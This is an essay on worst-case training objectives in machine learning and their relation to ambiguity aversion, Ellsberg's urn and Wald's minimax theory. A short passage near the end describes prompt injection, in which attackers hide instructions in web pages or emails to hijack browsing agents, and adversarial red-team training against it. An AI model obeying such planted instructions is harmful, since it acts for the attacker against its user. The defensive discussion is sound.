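# Do Worst-Case Objectives in Machine Learning Need a Defence of Ambiguity Aversion?

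## What worst-case training and ambiguity aversion are, and where they share a formula

Training a machine-learning model means searching for parameter values that keep a loss small. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on a single case, such as one image to label. Cases vary, so what matters is the expected loss: the average over all cases, with each case weighted by its probability. Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $\xi$ for a case, $h(\theta,\xi)$ for the loss on that case and $p$ for the distribution that generates the cases. The expected loss is then

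$$R_p(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\,[h(\theta,\xi)].$$

Nobody knows the $p$ from which future cases will come. The standard remedy, empirical risk minimisation, replaces $p$ with the empirical distribution, which gives each of the $n$ training examples weight $1/n$, and searches for the parameters that minimise the average loss. With little data, the search tends to pick parameters that fit accidents of the sample, and the model then does worse on new cases than on the training examples. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, liken this to the "optimizer's curse" of decision analysis. Even if the estimated loss of every candidate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen candidate is too low on average, because a candidate is more likely to be chosen when its loss is underestimated.

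Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) hedges against a wrong $p$. The user names a whole set of distributions, the ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$, and looks for the parameters whose expected loss is smallest under whichever member of the set is worst for them:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}}\ R_p(\theta).$$

A criterion of this form is a worst-case objective. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf's ambiguity set holds every distribution with that mean and variance. Such sets are large and include distributions that ample data would rule out, so later work often uses a ball instead, which contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the empirical distribution. A ball in Kullback–Leibler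 divergence contains only distributions that reweight cases already in the sample, while a ball in Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move and how far, also contains distributions with unseen cases. With a radius of zero, either ball holds only the empirical distribution, and DRO reduces to ordinary training.

A small case shows what the objective does to a model. Direct preference optimization is a method that fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers for which people have marked the better one. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds a worst-case objective to it, pair by pair. If $q$ is the estimated probability that a rater prefers the first answer, the ambiguity set contains every probability $p$ with

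$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho,$$

where the user picks $\rho$. Suppose that eight raters out of ten prefer the first answer, so that $q = 0.8$, and let $\rho = 1/16$. Then $p$ can differ from 0.8 by at most $\sqrt{0.16/16} = 0.1$, and the ambiguity set is the interval from 0.7 to 0.9. The expected loss is a straight line in $p$, so the worst case always sits at one end of the interval and takes no search to find. Let the loss be minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the rater in fact prefers. Two models then compare as follows.

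| Model's probability for the first answer | Expected loss if p = 0.9 | If p = 0.8 | If p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Ordinary training gives 0.8, which has the lowest possible loss if the estimate is right. The worst-case objective gives 0.7. For any model that favours the first answer, the worst case is that fewer raters than estimated prefer that answer, and 0.7 minimises the loss in that case. Choosing 0.7 over 0.8 raises the user's loss from 0.50 to 0.53 if the estimate was right, and lowers it from 0.64 to 0.61 if the estimate was too high.

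### The urn and the maxmin rule

Economists reached the same formula through a puzzle about bets. Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices that many reasonable people make deliberately and that no assignment of probabilities can explain. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use a version with 120 balls in an urn. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in a proportion the bettor does not know. The bettor chooses among four acts, each with a prize of 10, before someone draws a ball.

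| Act | Black | Red | Yellow | Chance of winning | Lowest expected prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 10/3 |
| f2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| f3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1/3 to 1 | 10/3 |
| f4 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2/3 | 20/3 |

Many people prefer f1 to f2 and also prefer f4 to f3. If both preferences came from a single distribution $P$, preferring f1 would require $P(\text{black}) > P(\text{red})$, and preferring f4 would require $P(\text{red}) + P(\text{yellow}) > P(\text{black}) + P(\text{yellow})$. Subtracting $P(\text{yellow})$ from both sides of the second inequality gives $P(\text{red}) > P(\text{black})$, which contradicts the first.

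The pair of choices violates the sure-thing principle, the statistician Leonard Savage's axiom that a choice between two acts should not depend on states in which they give the same result. If the ball is yellow, f1 and f2 both pay nothing. Raising that shared payment from 0 to 10 turns f1 into f3 and f2 into f4, so someone who prefers f1 to f2 should also prefer f3 to f4.

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known probabilities over bets with unknown ones, where no single probability distribution can explain the bettor's choices. A bettor who takes f1 over f2 may simply think that the urn holds few red balls, so only the two choices together show ambiguity aversion.

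Maxmin expected utility, which ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over a set of distributions, accounts for these choices, as the last column of the table shows. For the urn, let the set contain every distribution with $P(\text{black}) = 1/3$ and the remaining 2/3 split in any way between red and yellow, and treat the prizes as utilities. The value of f1 is 10/3 whatever the split. The value of f2 is $10 \times P(\text{red})$, which falls to 0 if there are no red balls. The worst case for f3 is an urn with no yellow balls, which leaves 10/3 from the black ones, and f4 is worth 20/3 under every split. The rule therefore ranks f1 above f2 and f4 above f3, as in Ellsberg's pattern. If losses are utilities multiplied by minus one, the rule becomes the minimax rule, which selects the act whose largest expected loss is smallest. This is the DRO formula, with acts in place of parameters.

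The least favourable distribution changes from act to act: it has no red balls for f2 and no yellow ones for f3. No single distribution can reproduce this change. In the raters example, $p = 0.7$ was the worst case for both models, so a user who simply believed that $p = 0.7$ would have picked the same model. A worst-case objective can therefore lead to a choice that shows no sign of ambiguity aversion. A drawback of maxmin is that it gives f1 and f3 the same value, although f3 pays whenever f1 pays and also pays on yellow. This is because the rule gives no credit for a prize that the worst distribution in the set would never deliver.

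### What the axioms give up

Expected utility rests on an independence axiom, the counterpart of the sure-thing principle when acts can be mixed. If someone prefers $f$ to $g$, the axiom requires that they also prefer a mixture of $f$ with any third act $h$ to the same mixture of $g$ with $h$. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986 working paper, published in a journal in 1989) keeps this requirement only where $h$ is constant, meaning that it pays the same in every state. The paper calls this weaker axiom certainty-independence and adds uncertainty aversion, which requires that if someone is indifferent between $f$ and $g$, a mixture of the two is at least as good as $f$. The remaining axioms are conventional and require that the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and that an act that does at least as well as another in every state ranks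 at least as high.

The urn shows why they made both changes. The act $g$, which pays 10 on yellow only, has a maxmin value of 0, the same as f2. A half-and-half mixture of the two pays 5 on red and 5 on yellow, so the unknown split no longer matters and the mixture is worth $5 \times 2/3 = 10/3$. Full independence rules out this gain. If f2 and $g$ are equally good, mixing each of them with $g$ should leave them equally good, so the half-and-half mixture should be worth no more than $g$. Gilboa and Schmeidler think the classical axiom fails to account for hedging. A constant act provides no hedge because it adds the same amount under every distribution, so mixing two acts with it in the same proportion doesn't change their ranking.

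They prove that a ranking of acts satisfies these axioms if and only if, for some utility function and some closed, convex set of distributions, it orders acts by their lowest expected utility over the set. Unless the person is indifferent among all acts, the preferences determine the set uniquely. Gilboa and Schmeidler say the set can describe the beliefs of a person who has too little information to form a single prior. It can also list the possible distributions in a statistical problem, in which case the theorem helps explain the minimax criterion of the statistician Abraham Wald.

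### Mapping preferences to training methods

The overlap goes beyond a single formula. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2024) pairs a series of economic models of choice with training methods. The unknown data distribution corresponds to the unknown state of the world, a parameter setting to an act, and expected loss to utility.

| Model of choice | How it scores an act | Training counterpart |
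|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Average utility under one distribution | Ordinary training and some regularised training |
| Maxmin expected utility | Lowest expected utility over a set | DRO with an ambiguity set |
| Variational preferences | Lowest value of expected utility plus a penalty on remote distributions | DRO with a soft penalty |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion | Average of a concave function of the expected utilities | DRO with a weighted average over distributions |

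Variational preferences replace the hard edge of the set with a charge for distance. In training terms, the adversary may use any distribution $p$ but pays for straying from a reference distribution $\hat{p}$:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{p}\ \{R_p(\theta) - \lambda D(p,\hat{p})\},$$

where $D$ measures the distance and $\lambda$ sets the price. A set with a hard edge corresponds to a charge of zero inside and infinity outside.

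Under smooth ambiguity aversion, the person applies a concave function to the expected utility under each candidate distribution, then takes a weighted average of the results. The concave function penalises spread, and there is no adversary. Suppose, for the same urn, that "all 80 are red" and "all 80 are yellow" get equal weight and the function is the square root. Then f1 scores 1.83 and f2 scores 1.29, while f4 scores 2.58 and f3 scores 2.49. The model again produces the Ellsberg choices, but this time f3 ranks well above f1. So a person can be averse to ambiguity without looking only at the worst case. Bariletto and colleagues note that, for one family of concave functions, maxmin and plain expected utility are the two limits of the smooth model.

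Their reading of ordinary regularised training bears most directly on what a formula reveals about its user. Regularisation adds a term to the training loss that discourages extreme parameters. Suppose that a user is unsure of the data distribution but willing to put probabilities on the candidates, by means of a Dirichlet process, a standard Bayesian prior over whole distributions. After $n$ observations, the expected loss averaged over the candidates is

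$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha}\,R_{\text{emp}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{n+\alpha}\,R_{p_0}(\theta),$$

where $R_{\text{emp}}$ is the average loss on the sample, $p_0$ is the user's prior guess at the distribution and $\alpha$ is the weight on that guess. In linear regression with squared loss, let $p_0$ be standard normal noise in both inputs and outcome. The second expected loss is then $1 + \lVert\theta\rVert^2$, since each coefficient can only add noise to the prediction. Up to a constant and a common factor, the user is minimising the sample loss plus $(\alpha/n)\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. This is ridge regression, one of the oldest regularised methods. The user has averaged over the uncertainty, as someone who maximises expected utility would, and Bariletto and colleagues accordingly classify the method as ambiguity-neutral.

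But worst-case reasoning also produces penalties on the size of the parameters. The 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues reports that DRO with a Wasserstein ball is often equivalent to ordinary training plus a norm penalty. A penalty term in a training script is therefore poor evidence of its author's attitude to ambiguity. The size of an ambiguity set is not much better evidence. Bariletto and colleagues point out that in the maxmin model, a larger set can mean that the person has less information or is more cautious, and the formula does not separate the two.

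### The appeal to psychology

Some DRO researchers treat the link to economics as support. In their survey, Kuhn and colleagues call theories such as maxmin expected utility the "theoretical underpinnings of DRO", and in the abstract they cite findings from psychology and neuroscience in favour of the worst-case criterion. These findings include a brain-imaging study in which the amygdala, a centre of emotional processing, was more active when people faced unknown odds than known ones. Other studies link choices under ambiguity to genetic variants and to the stress hormone cortisol, or show that rhesus macaques avoid ambiguous gambles for juice.

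This evidence describes how people and monkeys choose, but it does not show that they are right to choose that way, and it gives an engineer no reason to train a classifier the same way. People also commit the conjunction fallacy, judging an event less likely than one of its own special cases, and presumably this involves brain activity as well. Al-Najjar and Weinstein use the fallacy to illustrate the difference between describing a choice and justifying it, since people typically recognise the mistake once it is explained. They argue that Ellsberg choices are a similar mistake, which people would disown once they saw its consequences in decisions that unfold over time.

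Even as a description of how people choose, ambiguity aversion has mixed support. Experiments find it for gains at moderate probabilities, but they mostly find neutrality or a preference for ambiguity when the choice involves losses or low probabilities. This is a problem for anyone who wants to justify a rule for minimising losses by appealing to human preferences.

In a comment on Al-Najjar and Weinstein, Klaus Nehring credits them with showing that the economic literature is unclear about whether its models of ambiguity as a matter of taste are mainly meant to describe people or to advise them. The question is more pressing for DRO, because a training objective is a choice that needs a reason, not a description of people.

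### Does a shared formula bring a shared commitment?

If DRO rests on maxmin preferences, every objection to those preferences is also an objection to DRO, but the objections may not apply if the two share only a formula. Which is true depends on why the user optimizes for the worst case, and people give two kinds of reason for doing so.

An instrumental defence justifies the objective by what it achieves by the user's own standard, without appealing to a preference for known odds. Most of the reasons in the tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues are of this kind. If the ambiguity set contains the true distribution, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the user's actual expected loss. The optimisation is often tractable. With a well-chosen radius, the solution converges to the best one as data accumulate. Someone who always follows Savage's axioms could accept all three reasons.

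A normative defence holds that ambiguity-averse preferences are themselves rational. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) give one in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*. They imagine a health official deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and cause others, and nobody knows the probabilities. Under Savage's axioms, the official must act on some precise probability, but any number would be arbitrary and hard to defend to bereaved parents. They argue that it is more rational to admit ignorance and build caution into the decision, for instance through a worst-case rule. They concede that this breaks the sure-thing principle, which they too find compelling, and conclude that in such cases there may be no perfectly rational choice. The argument has force against false precision but gives less support to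 the worst-case rule in particular, since they accept that the official could instead fall back on a default, such as established medical practice.

The tutorial gives one reason that looks technical but is normative. It is a theorem that anyone whose preferences meet certain "natural conditions" must rank decisions by their worst-case loss. One condition is that a decision is at least as good as another if its possible loss distributions are a subset of the other's. In the urn example, the chance of winning is 1/3 with f1 and anywhere from 1/3 to 1 with f3. The condition therefore ranks f1 at least as high as f3, even though f3's chance of winning is never lower. This condition brings ambiguity aversion into the theorem as a premise.

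One can tell which defence a project relies on by asking whether the user would drop the worst-case objective on learning that it did not serve their own standard of success. For example, the user with the ten raters might want low loss on future raters, and learn that on hundreds of earlier tasks of the same kind, worst-case models had higher loss on future raters than ordinary models did. A user with an instrumental defence would then switch to ordinary training. If they kept the worst-case objective because the odds on this task are still unknown, they would be relying on a preference that needs a normative defence.

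The test is informative only if the news leaves the odds unknown, because anyone who learns the true distribution will stop using a set of distributions, however averse to ambiguity they are. The standard must also be something other than a low worst-case loss, since the objective could never fail by that measure. If a customer or regulator demands a guarantee for every distribution in the set, meeting that demand counts as an ordinary standard, and the defence remains instrumental.

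Some users decide whether to use a worst-case objective by trying several radii, including zero, and keeping the one with the lowest loss on data held out from training. If zero does best, they drop the worst-case objective. Other users fix the radius in advance and keep it whatever the held-out results, and their motive is harder to identify. They may be sensibly cautious about future changes, which held-out data cannot reveal, or they may simply dislike unknown odds.

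## Find out whether a real opponent chooses the data

A user may fix the radius of an ambiguity set in advance, regardless of what the held-out data show, for a reason other than ambiguity aversion. An opponent may be choosing the data to make the model fail, as when a spammer rewrites a message until it gets past the filter. The worst case is then a forecast of what the opponent will do, and planning for it is ordinary expected-utility reasoning.

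Suppose a guard can watch channel A or channel B but not both. One threat arrives each day. Missing it causes a loss of 4 on A and 1 on B, and a threat on the watched channel causes no loss. Each day the guard picks a channel at random, watching A with probability $w$. The expected loss is $4(1-w)$ if the threat comes on A and $w$ if it comes on B.

| Share of days watching A | Loss if the threat is on A | Loss if the threat is on B | Loss if 10% of threats are on A, by chance |
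|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |

The minimax guard watches A 80% of the time and loses 0.8 against any opponent. Under any other plan, the guard would lose more than 0.8 on one of the two channels.

Suppose the guard is sure that an opponent studies the guard's habits and then strikes wherever the expected damage is greater. The guard can then predict the expected damage under each plan, $\max\{4(1-w),\,w\}$, which is lowest at $w = 0.8$. As in Ellsberg's urn, the worst distribution changes with the choice, but here it changes because the opponent observes the plan and reacts to it. If we define the unknown state as the opponent's way of reacting rather than the channel, a single probability distribution describes the guard's beliefs and the sure-thing principle holds.

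The guard need not be certain. Let $q$ be the probability that such an opponent is at work, and suppose that otherwise threats arise by chance, 10% on A and 90% on B. The expected loss is

$$q\,\max\{4(1-w),\,w\} + (1-q)(0.4 + 0.5w).$$

For $w$ up to 0.8, the expected daily loss changes at a rate of $0.5 - 4.5q$ per unit of $w$, so raising $w$ reduces the loss when $q$ exceeds 1/9. A guard who puts the chance of an opponent above about 11% should therefore follow the minimax plan, and one who puts it lower should always watch B. If the guard is sure that there is no opponent, the minimax plan has an expected loss of 0.8 a day, compared with 0.4 for always watching B.

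### What to ask about the opponent

Before relying on a worst-case objective for this reason, the user should ask whether anyone gains from the model's loss and, if so, whether that person can see the model and what they can change. The guard's best plan depends on all three answers.

Minimax assumes that the opponent wants to hurt the guard as much as possible, but many attackers have other goals. A smuggler who earns the same on either channel will use whichever one the guard watches less. A guard who knows this can watch A slightly more than half the time, which sends the smuggler to B and keeps the loss to just over 0.5 a day. The minimax plan would still cap the loss, but at 0.8.

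The 80% plan also assumes that the opponent knows the guard's habits but not today's choice. If the opponent can see where the guard is standing, randomising doesn't help, and the best the guard can do is always watch A and lose 1 on B. If the opponent can't see even the habits but reasons as carefully as the guard, then in equilibrium the opponent threatens A 20% of the time. Every plan then has an expected loss of 0.8, so expected utility allows the 80% plan but doesn't require it.

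Finally, an opponent may control only part of the data. If an opponent places a twentieth of the threats and the rest arrive by chance, $q = 0.05$ in the formula. That is below 1/9, so the guard should still always watch B.

### Adversarial training

The best-known worst-case objective in machine learning that assumes an opponent is adversarial training. It began as a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple account of why tiny changes to an input can do so much damage. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts each of $n$ inputs by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction moves the total by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. In an image with thousands of pixels,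 shifts too small to notice add up to a large change in the total.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether training on random changes protects a network against deliberate ones. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of images of handwritten digits that had been altered to fool it. Training on images altered this way reduced the error to 17.9%, but training on images with random noise of the same maximum size left it between 86% and 90%, because random shifts mostly cancel out. Averaging over possible changes therefore gave almost no protection against an opponent who chooses the change.

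The formula that became standard comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label, $D$ the distribution of ordinary cases and $L$ the loss. The set $S$ contains the changes $\delta$ that the attacker can make, for instance all those that shift each colour value of each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range. In DRO terms, the ambiguity set contains every distribution reachable by changing each case within $S$. Training alternates between the two problems. For each image, the algorithm takes repeated small steps that raise the loss, bringing the total change back into $S$ after each step. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images.

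Mądry and colleagues present the formula as a guarantee that no permitted attack succeeds if the loss is small for every change in $S$. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted that one can read adversarial training either as learning to play a game or as minimising an upper bound on the expected loss under random noise. The second reading involves no opponent. But both the guarantee and the bound require the true inner maximum, which a search by small steps can miss. As a result, published robustness figures have often been too high. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported.

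Adversarially trained models have become more robust since then, but they are still less accurate than ordinary models on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues' best network classified 46% of attacked images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. Its most robust CIFAR-10 model gets 75.28% right under a standard suite of attacks with the 8/255 limit. On unaltered images it gets 93.6% right, while the best ordinary model gets 99.5%. When Bunzel could match robust and ordinary models by architecture, the robust ones were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on which of four benchmarks was used.

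We can use these figures in the same kind of calculation as the guard's. Suppose that attackers alter a share $r$ of the inputs, that the ordinary model gets every altered input wrong, and that all errors are equally bad. The ordinary model is then right on $99.5(1-r)$ per cent of inputs, and the robust one on $93.6(1-r) + 75.28r$ per cent. The robust model does better once $r$ exceeds about 7%. A user who expects more attacks than that has an instrumental defence of adversarial training. A user who expects far fewer needs another reason to use it, such as that the errors attackers cause are much worse than other errors.

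### Do the attackers exist?

Researchers who study small changes to images have mostly not found a real opponent limited to them. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would need to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling case. The stock example in the research literature was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car, but someone who wants to cause a crash can cover the sign or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Malware writers can rewrite their code in any way that keeps it working, so a limit on the number of altered features doesn't describe what they can do. People who stream boxing matches illegally crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind visible changes. These attackers are real and respond to the defender's model, but the set $S$ leaves out most of what they do.

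One can defend the small-change setting as a minimum, since a model that fails against tiny changes will also fail against an attacker with more freedom. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call it a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness, and add that even this problem remains largely unsolved. This defence seems fair for a research benchmark, but it is a weaker reason to deploy a particular model, because robustness to tiny changes can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a stop-sign classifier that resists such changes but does worse on ordinary signs.

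*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) found no documented case in which a malicious actor had used adversarial examples computed from a model's gradients to cause harm in a working system. Attackers who tried to fool vision systems typically used cruder means, such as wearing a mask. Victims may not notice gradient-based attacks or may keep quiet about them, so the absence of documented cases is only moderate evidence that they are rare. Still, a user who claims that 7% of inputs will be hostile needs to supply evidence for that claim.

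Language models that act on a user's behalf are in a different position. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, hoping the model will follow them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that clicks and types inside the user's browser, and notes that this makes the agent a more valuable target. Here all three answers point to a real opponent, because an attacker can profit from the agent's mistakes, try out attacks on a public product, and put any text on a page they control.

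In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, against a range of defending models and used it to train its products. One of the resulting models, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed a sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct prompt injections as the company's best model of four months earlier. This resembles worst-case training, but no formula defines $S$. Rando and colleagues point out that researchers almost always let attackers of language models write anything they like, so the defender has no bounded set over which to prove a guarantee. The improvement is good evidence about attacks like those in the benchmark, but it doesn't limit what a more inventive attacker could do.

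### Bounds that hold for every sequence

A learner that keeps receiving data doesn't always have to decide whether an opponent is choosing them. In online learning with expert advice, a learner chooses one of $N$ sources of advice, called experts, in each of $T$ rounds. It then sees every expert's loss, a number between 0 and 1. The losses can follow any sequence. They may be random, or an opponent may choose them, knowing the probability that the learner will pick each expert but not which one it will pick.

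The exponential-weights algorithm gives expert $i$ a weight of $e^{-\eta L_i}$, where $L_i$ is the expert's total loss so far and $\eta$ is a learning rate, and then draws an expert with probability proportional to its weight. Experts with poor records soon have almost no influence. Regret is the learner's total expected loss minus the total loss of the expert that turns out to be best. For every sequence,

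$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The proof follows the sum of the weights. By the end, the sum is at least the weight of the best expert, so if that expert did well, the sum can't have shrunk much. But in each round where the learner expects to lose $\ell$, the sum shrinks at least by a factor of $e^{-\eta\ell + \eta^2/8}$. Comparing the two over $T$ rounds gives the bound. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln N/T}$ makes the two terms equal and the bound as small as possible:

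$$\text{regret} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln N}.$$

With 10,000 rounds and 10 experts, this bound is about 107, or roughly 0.01 per round. If the best expert loses 2,000 in total, the learner's expected loss is at most 2,107.

The bound is proved for every sequence, including the worst, so it also holds on average under any probability distribution over sequences. Accepting it therefore requires no particular attitude to ambiguity. Someone who follows all of Savage's axioms can use their own beliefs as the distribution and get a bound on their expected regret, and the same bound holds for someone who dislikes unknown odds.

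The guard can use the algorithm too, with "watch A" and "watch B" as the two experts, as long as the guard finds out each day where the threat came. Losses now run up to 4, so the bound is four times as large, about 235 over 10,000 days or 0.024 a day. If threats arise by chance with 10% on A, always watching B loses 0.4 a day on average, so the guard using the algorithm loses at most about 0.424. If an opponent chooses the threats, always watching the better of the two channels would have lost at most 0.8 a day, whatever the mix of threats, so the guard loses at most about 0.824. The guard doesn't have to guess which case applies.

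Against a real opponent, the bound guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as the best expert, so the learner may still do badly if all the experts are bad. The bound also compares the learner with the experts on the losses that actually occurred. But if the opponent was reacting to the learner's earlier choices, a guard who had watched A from the start might have faced quite different threats.

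### Nature as an opponent

Most uses of DRO involve no attacker. Nobody sets newspaper demand or selects next year's patients to make a model fail. The formula still has an inner maximisation, which Kuhn and colleagues call "nature's subproblem", as if nature picked the distribution after seeing the parameters. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, describe an explicit game between an agent and a bookie who selects a distribution from the set. Equilibrium play gives the minimax rule, but the right response to new evidence depends on whether the bookie moves before or after the evidence arrives.

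Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that an imaginary opponent of this kind explains Ellsberg's choices. They argue that people who offer bets in everyday life usually know more than the person they approach, or can influence the odds. A used-car buyer, for example, is wise to assume that the seller knows the car's faults. People therefore form a habit of avoiding bets that others could rig, and they carry it into a laboratory where nobody can rig the odds. The habit fits Ellsberg's choices, which would be correct if the organiser could fill the urn after hearing the bet. The organiser would then leave out red balls if the bet was on red, and yellow balls if it was on black or yellow. But an urn filled beforehand can't lack both colours, since 80 of its balls are red or yellow.

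In support, they cite an experiment by Yoram Halevy (2007). Among subjects who could correctly work out the overall odds of a two-stage lottery, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of those who could not were averse to it. This is good evidence that ambiguity aversion goes together with a mistake. It is weaker evidence for their explanation, because having trouble multiplying probabilities is different from habitually suspecting the other side. Choices alone can't settle the matter either, because, as they note, under mild conditions any ambiguity-averse person behaves exactly like someone playing against an opponent who sets the odds.

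If they are right about the urn, using DRO when no opponent chooses the data may repeat the error on a larger scale. Its user would be guarding against next year's patients as a buyer guards against a used-car dealer. A guard who applied the minimax plan to threats that arise by chance would make the same mistake and lose twice as much as necessary.

A natural reply is that the game is only a device for computing a guarantee. The worst distribution in the set gives an upper bound on expected loss, and if the set contains the true distribution, that bound holds however the data were produced. An engineer can likewise check a bridge with a heavy lorry in every lane without believing that anyone would arrange such a load. Some defenders of ambiguity aversion read their own formulas similarly. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, a reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, calls maxmin and its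 relatives "merely convenient mathematical stand-ins" for a person's preferences. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, warns that a formula can't establish a motive, though it may suggest one.

I find no fault in the reply as far as it goes.

It shows that DRO users need not hold a false belief about nature, but it doesn't explain why they should choose the plan with the lowest guarantee. Every plan guarantees a maximum loss, which is 4 for always watching B and 0.8 for the 80% plan. That maximum is also a forecast of the loss only when the guard faces a real opponent. Against nature, the guard needs a reason to prefer a lower maximum to a lower expected loss, such as a contract that caps the loss.

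How much loss the choice adds depends on where the ambiguity set comes from. If records put the share of threats on A between 5% and 15%, always watching B loses at most $4 \times 0.15 = 0.6$, which is less than the 0.8 lost by watching A 80% of the time. Always watching B is then the best plan under the worst-case objective, and also under an average over the range. If the range instead runs from 5% to 50%, the worst-case plan is to watch A 80% of the time, as it would be against an opponent. The same is true of any range that extends to both sides of 20%. A set that lists everything an opponent could do will usually be that wide. A user who borrows such a set for data that nobody is manipulating therefore accepts extra loss to guard against a nonexistent opponent, even if they never believed there was one.

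## Separate a guarantee for a learning procedure from a preference among acts

Statisticians have a reason to care about the maximum loss even when no opponent chooses the data. They often choose a method before any data arrive, without knowing the conditions in which people will use it, and they want to state in advance how large its error can be. Many users of DRO want the same guarantee. The method with the best guarantee minimises the maximum loss, so someone with maxmin preferences would choose it too, even though wanting a guarantee looks like a plain engineering requirement.

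### Wald's framework

The mathematician Abraham Wald developed this way of judging methods between 1939 and 1950. A problem in Wald's theory starts with an unknown parameter $p$, which fixes the distribution of the data. The statistician sees data $X$ and then takes an action, and a loss function $L$ gives the damage that each action does under each value of $p$. A procedure $\delta$ assigns an action to every data set that could turn up. Its risk function is the expected loss over those data sets:

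$$\text{risk}(p,\delta)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim p}\,[L(p,\delta(X))].$$

This is a curve, with one value for each $p$. When two procedures' curves cross, neither procedure is better for every $p$, and the statistician needs some way to choose. Someone with a prior, a probability distribution over $p$, can use it to average each curve and choose the procedure with the lowest average, called a Bayes procedure. Wald's minimax procedure has the curve with the lowest peak.

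Wald made only modest claims for the minimax rule, as *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) shows. In 1939 he wrote that minimax "seems reasonable" if the statistician does not take priors into account. In 1943, after a US Navy captain complained that gunnery trials used too many shells, Wald devised tests that can stop after any shot. He thought it "perhaps more reasonable" to minimise the maximum expected number of shots when nobody knows how often the hypothesis under test is true. By 1950 he described statistics as a game against Nature. He conceded that Nature can hardly want the statistician to lose, but found it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did.

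Wald didn't believe that a prior always exists, but he used priors as mathematical tools. In 1947 he proved that, under suitable conditions, for any procedure there is a Bayes procedure that does at least as well. Minimax procedures are usually Bayes procedures for some prior, which the statistician need not believe. A statistician who guards against the worst case and one who averages over a prior can therefore both choose from the Bayes procedures, and they differ only in which one they choose.

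### What a guarantee buys and costs

Suppose an inspector tests 100 parts from a large batch, finds $X$ of them defective, and must estimate the batch's share $p$ of defective parts under squared-error loss. The obvious estimate is the sample proportion, $X/100$, which is right on average and has risk $p(1-p)/100$. The minimax estimate is $(X+5)/110$, as if the inspector had tested ten more parts and found five defective.

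The imaginary parts pull the estimate towards one half. That makes it less sensitive to chance but biased, and the two effects exactly offset each other. The variance is $100p(1-p)/110^2$ and the squared bias is $(5-10p)^2/110^2$, so

$$\text{risk}=\frac{100p(1-p)+25-100p(1-p)}{12{,}100}=\frac{25}{12{,}100}\approx 0.00207,$$

whatever $p$ is.

| True share defective | Risk of X/100 | Risk of (X + 5)/110 |
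|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.00020 | 0.00207 |
| 10% | 0.00090 | 0.00207 |
| 30% | 0.00210 | 0.00207 |
| 50% | 0.00250 | 0.00207 |

No procedure has a lower peak risk than the minimax estimate $(X+5)/110$. This estimate has the same risk at every $p$, so a procedure with a lower peak would have lower risk at every $p$, and therefore a lower average risk under any prior. But $(X+5)/110$ is the Bayes procedure for the Beta(5, 5) prior, which is bell-shaped and centred on one half, so no procedure has a lower average risk under that prior.

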